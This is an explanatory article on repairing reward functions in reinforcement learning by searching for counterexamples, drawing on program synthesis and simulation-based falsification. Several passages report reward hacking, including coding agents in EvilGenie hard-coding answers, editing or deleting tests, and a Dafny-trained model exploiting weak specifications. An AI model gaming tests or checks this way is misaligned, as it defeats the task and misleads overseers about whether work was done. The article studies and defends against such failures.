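# Counterexample-guided repair of reward functions in reinforcement learning

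## Reward loopholes and the search-and-repair loop

Counterexample-guided reward repair corrects the reward function of a reinforcement-learning system. A person or program searches for a situation in which the reward favours the wrong behaviour, changes the reward to fix that case, and searches again. The procedure comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification. The search for bad situations closely resembles the simulation testing of cars and other controlled machines.

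Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulator, a game or a stretch of real road. At each step it observes something of the environment's state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards along a whole run (a trajectory), usually with later rewards counting for less:

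$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function if it has the highest expected return.

A traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows how a high return can accompany a bad result. The simulation has a highway with an on-ramp, where most cars follow a fixed model of human driving. The agent controls the acceleration of the rest, and observes the position and speed of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The designers want a short average commute, which is the intended objective, but they train the agent on a proxy reward, the average speed of all the cars. This proxy looks harmless because faster traffic ordinarily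 means shorter trips. Small neural networks trained on it learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars and never merge.

Suppose nineteen cars travel on the highway at 30 metres per second and one car waits to join. If it merges and all twenty cars settle at 28, that is the average speed. If it never moves, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car never merges, even though its passenger never arrives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies the same kind of merge, in which the stopped car also holds up everyone behind it, so commute times on the ramp grow without limit.

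A loophole is a way to score highly on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective, and reward hacking is the use of a loophole. DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is designed to find high-scoring policies. A strong correlation between the proxy and the objective gives little protection. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies for traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of them led to a drop in true performance, although proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. Four of those drops came suddenly as the policy network grew, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

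### Reward design by trial and error

Designers usually fix reward loopholes by hand. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, edit the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this process slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many specialists in the task lack. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe the same cycle for a self-driving car. The engineer tunes the reward on some representative traffic scenes, test-drives the car, finds a scene where the reward leads to bad driving, and revises the reward. They note that for many systems the process never ends. The car, for example, keeps meeting unforeseen road layouts after deployment.

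Language models have begun to take over the designer's role. In *CRAFT* (2025), which trains teams of robots, one model reads a failed reward, the reason it failed and the learning curves, and writes advice. A second model then rewrites the reward. The system in *ROOT* (2026) keeps a tree of earlier reward programs, selects one to revise, and trains a policy from scratch for each revision. Like a human designer's revisions, these respond to behaviour that appeared in training.

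In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how well people design reward functions. They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with experience or coursework in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Participants wrote a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, and also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.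 There are 12 possible placements of food and water. Each is an environment configuration, one setting of everything that can vary in the task, and the reward had to work in all of them.

To test a reward in one placement of food and water, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for it by value iteration, a planning method suited to small problems. They counted the reward as valid there if this policy scored as well as one computed from the true score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had chosen a valid reward, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

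One of those rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for fed and not thirsty. It was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but invalid when they were in opposite ones, because of the length of the walk between them. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are 3 steps apart at best and 9 at worst. The agent's chance of covering the distance without becoming thirsty is 0.9³, about 73%, on the short walk and 0.9⁹, about 39%, on the long one. On the long walk, it usually becomes thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back, receiving −0.05 a step, whereas staying at the water and drinking gives it a fairly steady 0.5. The optimal policy in that case is to remain hungry beside the water. The same participant remarked in the session that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would "accumulate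 positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", yet the submitted reward gives 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues trace most such errors to a habit of ranking states. About 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, but the repeated attempts had limited benefit. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that was valid in the easy placements, 15 had passed over another that did much better under at least one of three standard learning algorithms.

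The sample is small and mostly students, and the evidence comes from a single gridworld, so the percentages may not carry over to professional work on other tasks. But this was an easy reward design task, with only four numbers to choose and a written score to aim for. Checking the placements one by one exposed faults that a handful of training runs on random placements had missed.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

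Program synthesis has had a systematic form of this cycle since 2006, when Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, built a compiler for "sketches". A sketch is a program with holes in the places where the programmer would rather not work out the details. The programmer also supplies a specification, for instance a slow but obviously correct program for the same job. The compiler must fill the holes with constants so that the two programs agree on every input. With $P$ for the specification, $S$ for the sketch, $c$ for the constants and $x$ for the input, the problem is to find out whether

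$$\exists c \;\, \forall x : \; P(x) = S(x, c)$$

Trying every candidate $c$ against every input $x$ is infeasible. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) mentions simple sketches with around 2³² possible inputs, and others with more than 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill the holes.

The compiler therefore divides the work between two solvers. One proposes constants that are right for a short list of inputs. The other looks for any input at all on which the proposal is wrong. Such an input is a counterexample; it joins the list, and the first solver proposes again. Solar-Lezama's "Hello World" for sketching is the line `y = x * ??`, with the requirement that `y` equal `x + x`. The question marks are the hole, and a run of the loop on it might go like this:

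1. The starting input, picked at random, is x = 0. Every constant gives the right answer there, so the first solver returns an arbitrary one, say 5.
2. The second solver compares 5x with x + x over all inputs and returns x = 1, where the values are 5 and 2.
3. The list now holds 0 and 1. Only the constant 2 is right for both, and the first solver proposes it.
4. The second solver finds no input on which 2x and x + x differ, and the loop ends.

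The input x = 1 ruled out the constant 5 and every other constant except 2. Inputs like this make the loop fast. Solar-Lezama's working hypothesis is that for most sketches, a few inputs covering the common case and the corner cases are enough to determine the solution. In one sketch of the AES encryption standard, the synthesizer derived more than 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants after analysing only 600 candidates. The hypothesis fails, for example, when the unknown is a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers. Each input then gives information about only one entry, so the loop needs as many rounds as there are inputs.

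The second solver is a complete checker, meaning that it always finds a counterexample if one exists. If it finds none, the program is correct on every input in its range. If the first solver finds no solution, no filling of the holes can work and the sketch itself is at fault. The loop must eventually end in one of these two ways because the set of inputs is finite. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) named a generalised version counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), where "inductive" refers to generalising from examples. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes the scheme more abstractly, as an exchange between a learner that proposes candidates and an oracle that answers queries about them (typically a solver, sometimes a person).

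Engineers who test control systems often cannot use a complete checker, because the systems are complex and verification is undecidable for many of them. They use falsification instead, which *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026), a report on a competition for such tools, describes as a search for starting configurations and time-varying inputs that make an executable model violate a requirement. Robustness, the margin by which a simulated run meets the requirement, guides the search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Robustness is then 120 minus the peak speed in that window. A run that peaks at 119.6 has robustness 0.4, and one that reaches 120.2 has robustness −0.2 and is a counterexample. A falsifier such as S-TaLiRo or Breach varies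 the throttle and brake to try to push robustness below zero. The counterexamples it finds are real, but it may miss some, so failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the requirement.

### From programs to rewards

The parts of CEGIS have counterparts in reward design:

| Program synthesis | Reward repair |
|---|---|
| Candidate program | Candidate reward function |
| Failing input | Environment configuration, plus a behaviour that the reward favours there |
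| Formal specification | Intended objective |
| Checking solver | Oracle: a model checker, a simulator search, a person or a judging model |
| Growing list of inputs | Growing list of counterexamples |
| Solver that fills the holes | Repair of the reward |

A single input can show that a program is wrong, because the input determines the program's output. A reward function produces no behaviour of its own, so a counterexample to it needs both a configuration and something an agent would do there to earn the reward. In Hungry Thirsty, the counterexample is the opposite-corner placement and the policy of staying at the water.

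He and Dragan's method is close to this scheme. The designer keeps a set of environments and a reward meant to work in all of them, and adds each newly found environment where the reward fails. The robot's software searches for these environments. It treats the current reward as evidence about the true one, and proposes the environment in which the designer's next revision would be most informative. In a simplified driving task, these proposals tended to be edge cases for the current reward, and the car's behaviour in held-out environments improved more quickly as a result.

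The correspondence holds less well for the specification. A sketch comes with a reference program or a set of tests that the solver can consult about any input. Reward designers rarely have an equivalent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the true objective as unobservable and approximate it using people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. He and Dragan assume no written constraints, because such constraints are incomplete or hard to state in the settings they consider. The oracle is then a person, or a model standing in for one, and can give wrong answers, whereas Jha and Seshia's theory assumes every answer is correct.

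A designer with a full specification can sometimes train on it directly instead of using a proxy. Every algorithm available in the Hungry Thirsty study, for example, could learn from the true score. But a test that is good enough to recognise a failure can still be a poor training signal. A score of 1 for success and 0 for anything else often gives a learner too little to go on, which is why designers write denser rewards. Human judgement is impractical to collect at every step of training.

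The other difficulty is that checking a reward usually requires training. A program can be checked on one input by running it, but checking a reward means finding out which behaviour it favours, and outside small gridworlds that takes a training run for each candidate. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, which needs comparatively little computation. For deep networks, they cut the number to 107 because each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train. The result also depends on the learner. When they ranked the same rewards under different algorithms, most pairs of rankings were uncorrelated. In the traffic simulation, the larger networks used a loophole that the smaller ones did not. A reward can pass the check because the agent was too weak to find the loophole, or fail because training went badly, in which case editing the reward addresses the wrong fault.

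The sketch compiler always stops with either a correct program or a proof that no correct program fits the sketch. Both guarantees depend on a written specification, a finite set of inputs and a checker that misses no errors. If these conditions don't all hold, does the loop still stop? How much of the configuration space has a search covered when it finds no counterexample? How often do repaired rewards fail again under a new attack?

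## What counts as a counterexample to a reward

To define a counterexample precisely, let $\varphi$ be a requirement that every policy either meets or violates in a given configuration, for instance that a parcel reaches its destination. Let $J_k(\pi, r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ in configuration $k$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the near-optimal policies are

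$$\mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(r, k) = \{\pi : J_k(\pi, r) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_k(\pi', r) - \varepsilon\}$$

The reward $r$ is sound on a set of configurations if, in each of them, every near-optimal policy meets $\varphi$. A counterexample is a pair $(k, \pi)$ where $\pi$ is near-optimal for $r$ in configuration $k$ but violates $\varphi$ there.

The definition includes a tolerance because learning algorithms seldom reach the exact optimum. It covers only deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. If it included randomised policies, $\varphi$ would have to allow a small rate of failure, because a policy that fails once in a million runs may lose so little return that it stays near-optimal.

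The closest published condition comes from Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. They look for the smallest change to a reward that makes every approximately optimal deterministic policy admissible, meaning that it avoids forbidden actions in the states it visits. Their condition applies to a single environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a stricter condition, that every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Soundness can fail in the same way. For example, in a one-step task, $\varphi$ might require a left turn in one configuration and a right turn in another. If the reward function receives the same information in both,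 no reward is sound on both.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot receives 10 for delivering a parcel and $w$ each time it passes a checkpoint, a bonus that the designers added to encourage progress. The requirement $\varphi$ is that the parcel arrives. The direct route passes one checkpoint and earns $10 + w$. Configuration $k$ also contains a loop on which the robot can pass the checkpoint $k$ times before time runs out, without delivering anything. The loop earns $kw$. With no discounting, no other routes and a negligible tolerance, the reward is sound at $k$ only if

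$$10 + w > kw, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \frac{10}{k-1}$$

The example is a simplified version of a well-known failure in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions this failure.

Suppose the designers start with $w = 1$, so the direct route earns 11. Loops of up to 10 passes do no harm. At $k = 11$ the two routes tie and the robot may learn either one, and from $k = 12$ the loop earns more. If a search returns a layout with $k = 15$, the loop earns 15, and this layout together with the policy of driving round the loop is a counterexample. To rule it out, the designers need $w$ below 10/14, or about 0.714, and they choose 0.7.

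At $k = 15$ the direct route now earns 10.7 and the loop 10.5, so the repair works there, but only by 0.2. A learning algorithm that often ends up 0.2 short of the optimum could still learn the loop. The next search finds a layout with $k = 20$, where the loop earns 14 and the direct route 10.7. This second counterexample refutes the repaired reward.

### Why the check is harder than for a program

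A single run can confirm a counterexample to a program. For a reward, the statement to confirm is

$$\exists k, \pi : \; \neg\varphi(k, \pi) \;\text{ and }\; \forall \pi' : J_k(\pi', r) \le J_k(\pi, r) + \varepsilon$$

The second half ranges over all policies, so checking it requires solving an optimisation problem. Seeing the robot earn 15 on the loop is not enough to show that the loop is a counterexample. If another route delivered the parcel and passed ten checkpoints on the way, it would earn 20 at $w = 1$, and a well-trained robot would take that route instead.

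Equivalently, the reward is sound at $k$ exactly when the best return among policies that meet $\varphi$ exceeds, by more than $\varepsilon$, the best return among policies that violate it. In a small environment with a known model, a planner can compute both returns. Training a neural network gives only a lower bound on each, because training may miss a better policy. A trained robot that circles is therefore good evidence of a counterexample but not quite proof. A trained robot that delivers is little evidence of what a stronger learner would do, as Pan and colleagues found with larger networks in their traffic simulation.

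A fixed set of sample behaviours may not contain the behaviour that optimisation eventually produces, which is what matters for soundness, although checking the reward on a fixed set would be easier. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. Developers may correct a reward model's bias towards long answers, for example, and confirm the correction on a fixed audit set. But the language model then trains on answers it produces itself, and the optimisation pressure can shift to another feature that correlates with length.

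Repair is hard too, even when the environment is fully known. Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding an optimal sound change to a reward is NP-hard, and so is approximating the optimum to within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{|S| \cdot |A|}$, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. The problem is hard because a short list of forbidden actions can leave exponentially many admissible policies, any of which might be optimal under the new reward. It becomes much easier when the designer lists the acceptable policies and wants all of them to be optimal. For a finite set of fully known environments, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues then finds a single suitable reward in polynomial time whenever one exists.

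### Other definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues compare the proxy with a true reward function directly, without a requirement $\varphi$. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward for cleaning these rooms is 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), but the true reward reverses that order (2.5 and 3), so the rewards are hackable. The proxy's best policy is still to clean all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward. If the tolerance is below 1, this is the only near-optimal policy, so the proxy is sound for any requirement that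 a fully cleaned house meets.

Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because they assume nothing about the path that training takes. A learner might stop at a mediocre policy, so the order of mediocre policies matters too. As a result, hardly any proxy passes. If the policies include randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. This follows because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions never disagree about the order of two points in a region with some volume, they must increase in the same direction.

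Considering only near-optimal policies does not help, because they also fill such a region. Soundness avoids the problem because a policy either satisfies $\varphi$ or doesn't, so if all the near-optimal policies deliver the parcel, their order doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* takes ordinary behaviour as the standard. Its definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes absurd cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy $\tilde{R}$ earns less true reward $R$ than the base policy does:

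$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

If $\pi$ is optimal for the proxy but does worse than the base policy on the true reward, it is a counterexample with zero tolerance, where $\varphi$ requires a policy to do at least as well as the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where the true reward is the negative of total commute time, the base policy scored about −2,280 and a policy trained on the proxy scored about −57,380.

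A poor base policy makes this standard easy to meet. If the base policy delivers half the parcels, a robot that delivers 60% and spends the other runs circling does not count as hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the strictest standard and call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy earns any less true return than the best possible policy. The designer can set $\varphi$ at either level or anywhere in between, but someone has to be able to tell whether a policy meets it.

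### Oracles and their errors

The oracle that applies $\varphi$ can make two kinds of error. A false alarm reports a failure where there is none, and the designers then alter a reward that was working. A miss leaves a loophole in place. The common oracles differ in how they err and in what each verdict costs:

| Oracle | Cost | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | Expert work to write it, then computer time | It forbids an acceptable behaviour | It leaves out part of the objective |
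| Held-out tests | Work to write them, then computer time | An honest solution fails on an edge case | A shortcut happens to pass |
| Human comparison | A person's time for every pair of runs | The person picks the worse run by mistake | Both runs are bad, and the person only ranks them |
| Judging model | One or more model calls | Unusual but honest work looks suspicious | A shortcut looks like honest work |

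Some formulas also give a robustness value, which a simulator search can use as a guide.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several oracles on the same programs. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with test cases and a test script that the agent could read and edit. An agent could pass by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. To detect this, they withheld up to ten test cases per problem, flagged every edit to the test files, had language models judge the finished programs, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

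On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the held-out tests wrongly flagged four legitimate programs that had passed the visible tests. They also missed three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code, which passed every test with a heuristic that does not solve the problem in general. Flagging edits to the tests also caused false alarms. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script six times, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct each time.

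The best judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors on the unambiguous problems, while the older GPT-3.5 missed four cases. These figures rest on only 12 examples of misbehaviour. Apart from spot checks, the researchers reviewed only programs that some method had flagged, so a program that every method missed would count as honest. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers, and most judges made about four errors. Nearly all of GPT-5's supposed errors on these problems were arguable, because it was unclear what should count as cheating.

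Gabor and colleagues also found programs with hard-coded answers that failed even the visible tests. These programs were attempts at reward hacking, but they are not counterexamples to the grader because it would not have rewarded them.

Human judgement usually serves as the reference for other oracles, and it is expensive. For *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. Five experts first spent three rounds agreeing on the true objective in each environment. Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes, about 14% of the total, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. Against these labels, a set of automatic detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Shihab and colleagues labelled the remaining episodes by agreement among the detectors, and they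 acknowledge that using those labels to test the detectors would be circular.

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons as a repair signal and assume that a person picks the better of two trajectories with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in true return. This probability is 73% when $d = 1$ and 95% when $d = 3$, so close cases need several answers. A comparison also doesn't determine whether $\varphi$ holds unless one of the runs is known to be acceptable.

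### Correct verdicts on weak specifications

A logical formula can avoid human error and guesswork but still be the wrong one. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a formal specification of what the program may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its output. The model received full reward if the verifier proved that its program met the specification, and partial reward if the program compiled but failed verification. A separate check withheld the reward if the model had changed the specification or disabled the verifier. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581.

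Tan then examined the model's programs for five of these tasks and found some specifications too weak. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function already defined in the same file. The model's program called that function.

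The verifier correctly accepted both programs, since both met their specifications. The cowbell program is useless. The farm program returns the correct area and would satisfy someone who only needed the program, but it is a failure because the training was supposed to teach the model to work out algorithms. With only five tasks examined, the thesis shows how the model exploited weak specifications but not how often.

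To fix this, Tan had another language model rate each specification for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much of the original reward came from weak specifications.

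*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a specification by measuring how many wrong answers it rejects. The method runs an existing program on a range of inputs, records the outputs and replaces them with wrong ones. The score is the share of these wrong answers that the specification rejects. In one example, a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires only that, for a non-empty list, the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it rejects the answer 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for an empty list, so it scores one in four. A stronger specification, which also requires the result to be in the list, scores three in four. The verifier accepts both specifications because it checks only that the program satisfies them.

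The cowbell specification would score poorly on this test because it accepts every wrong answer that is not negative. The farm specification would get a perfect score because it determines the output exactly, even though it reveals the solution. Huang and colleagues also measure a specification against an existing program, so a specification can fit the program perfectly and still be wrong if the program does not do what its users wanted.

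### Why not use the requirement as the reward?

Rewarding the agent directly for meeting $\varphi$, without a proxy, is the better choice when an oracle can check $\varphi$ easily, the check covers everything the designers want, and it gives the agent enough to learn from. Many requirements don't meet all three conditions.

Some rewards are too sparse to learn from, which is why the delivery robot's designers added a checkpoint bonus. But an agent can also exploit these added rewards. Tan found that the partial reward for compiling led the model towards standard templates that compiled but failed verification.

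Others are partial. For example, a reward for delivery alone gives the same value to a ten-minute delivery and a ten-hour one. The designers could keep the original reward and impose $\varphi$ as a constraint on the policy, which Skalse and colleagues list as one alternative to pure reward optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

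The number of verdicts required rules out many of the rest. Training on $\varphi$ needs a verdict for every episode, whereas a repair loop needs one only for the suspicious cases that a search finds. Tan's first training run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, nearly a hundred times the number of episodes that the experts labelled for Shihab and colleagues.

A verdict may also depend on the whole history, so that it is available only after the run. A standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. No standard reward makes exactly the four acceptable policies optimal. A reward for moving left is still sound, because every optimal policy under it always moves left. A proxy can therefore ensure that optimal policies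 satisfy $\varphi$ even when no standard reward expresses $\varphi$ exactly.

Even a dense check that takes little compute can be more useful outside the reward. Once an agent trains on $\varphi$, it can exploit any gap in $\varphi$, as happened with the Dafny specifications. In one experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack that one too with enough optimisation. Keeping $\varphi$ out of training only partly preserves it as a separate check, because each repair responds to failures that $\varphi$ detects. Over many rounds, the loop tends to leave the faults that $\varphi$ misses.

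## Finding failures by simulation

A falsifier needs a simulator, a written requirement and a rule for choosing the next input to try. S-TaLiRo and Breach are two toolboxes that combine these parts, mostly for models of cars, engines and other controlled machines. A search with either tool goes roughly as follows:

1. An engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and describes the possible inputs by a short list of numbers.
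2. The tool chooses values for these numbers and simulates the system.
3. It computes the robustness of the run.
4. If the robustness is below zero, the run is a counterexample and the search stops. Otherwise an optimiser chooses new values that may lower it, and the tool simulates again, until it runs out of simulations.

A standard test model simulates a car with an automatic transmission, using the throttle and brake over 50 seconds as inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set the throttle at seven evenly spaced times and the brake at three, and interpolate between them, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three times, the car barely stays below a speed of 120 for the required 20 seconds. With full throttle at all seven, it exceeds the limit.

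### Computing robustness

For a simple condition such as "distance above 1", the robustness at each moment is the margin, here the distance minus 1. Fixed rules extend this to longer requirements:

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | The larger of the two |
| always A | The minimum over time |
| eventually A | The maximum over time |

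"Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment breaks the requirement. "Eventually" takes the maximum because a single good moment meets it.

Suppose a car's distance from the car ahead is 5, 3 and 1.2 metres at three moments of a run, and it must always stay above 1 metre. The margins are 4, 2 and 0.2, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.2. If the last distance is 0.9 metres instead, the robustness is −0.1, and the run is a counterexample. If the requirement is instead that the distance eventually exceed 4 metres, the first run's margins are 1, −1 and −2.8, and the robustness is the largest of these, 1.

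The rules also cover nested requirements. One benchmark has a line of five cars and requires that, from every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars reach 15 within the next 30 seconds. The tool takes the largest margin in each 30-second window, then the smallest of those margins. It treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B".

### Choosing the next simulation

Robustness usually has many local minima and sharp corners as a function of the inputs, so the tools use optimisers that need only its value and no derivatives. Several kinds are in use:

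- Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and keeps any improvement. Early in the search it also keeps some changes for the worse, which helps it escape local minima.
- The cross-entropy method draws inputs from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and simulates where the model predicts low or very uncertain robustness.
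- Reinforcement learning trains an agent that controls the inputs during the run and earns reward for driving the system towards a violation.
- A language model receives the requirement and the earlier results as text and proposes the next input.

In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013), Jin, Donzé and colleagues added a simpler method to Breach. It draws random inputs and improves each one with Nelder–Mead, a local search that compares the values at a few nearby points.

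The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsifiers on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which each tool made ten attempts to falsify each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows results for four requirements with piecewise-constant inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations those attempts took. None of the 2026 entries used the cross-entropy method.

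| Requirement | Random sampling | Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | Bayesian (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1) |
| After changing into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (47.9) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 9 (293.6) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) |
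| A nested rule about gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (37.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (32.2) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (250.9) |

CRLFal was the most consistent of these tools, although its team limited it to 100 simulations per attempt. The team reported no results for some other models, such as a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5, found a violation of the speed limit on its first try every time but did worse than random sampling on the gear requirement and the five cars.

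These figures are only a rough guide to how well the optimisers perform, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model and added hand-written hints to the robustness score. Ψ-TaLiRo had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, and it samples 100 points before it starts using its statistical model. Its means of 37.4 and 32.2 therefore probably reflect this initial sampling more than Bayesian optimisation.

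Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested their language-model falsifier on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. The falsifier used GPT-5 mini and was limited to 100 simulations, while the 2025 tools they compared it with had 1,500. It came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten attempts, which would take luck for an optimiser that knows only the input ranges.

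Much of this advantage comes from the signal names. When the smaller GPT-5 nano received only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and one attempt failed. Once the prompt included the requirement and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. The full prompt also gives the moment when robustness was lowest and the signal values at that moment.

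Names help less when the link between input and failure is indirect. On one requirement for the magnet controller, GPT-5 mini found a failure in one attempt out of ten, after 97 simulations, while random sampling found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 38.6 simulations.

Results also varied with the language model used. For a requirement that all the gaps between the five cars stay above 7.5, GPT-5 mini found a violation in every attempt, GPT-5 nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. GPT-5 mini also had a higher reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference. An engineer who had used only gpt-oss-20b could have wrongly concluded that the requirement held.

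### Where robustness misleads the search

An optimiser can use robustness to search for a failure only if small changes in the input change the robustness value. Requirements about gears often lack this property because a car is either in second gear or not, so robustness stays constant over large regions of the input space and then jumps. Jin and colleagues had this problem with a requirement about second gear, and got their best result by turning off Breach's local search and sampling at random. ATheNA's team gave robustness no weight on two of the four gear requirements and relied on hand-written hints about the shape of the throttle and brake signals.

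Signals with different scales cause another problem. Suppose the speed must stay below 120 mph and the engine below 4,500 rpm, and a run peaks at 100 mph and 4,450 rpm. The margins are 20 and 50, so the robustness is the smaller one, 20. But the engine is only about 1% from its limit, while the speed is 17% from its limit. An input that raises only the engine's peak, to 4,475 rpm, leaves the robustness at 20, so the robustness doesn't guide the optimiser towards that input.

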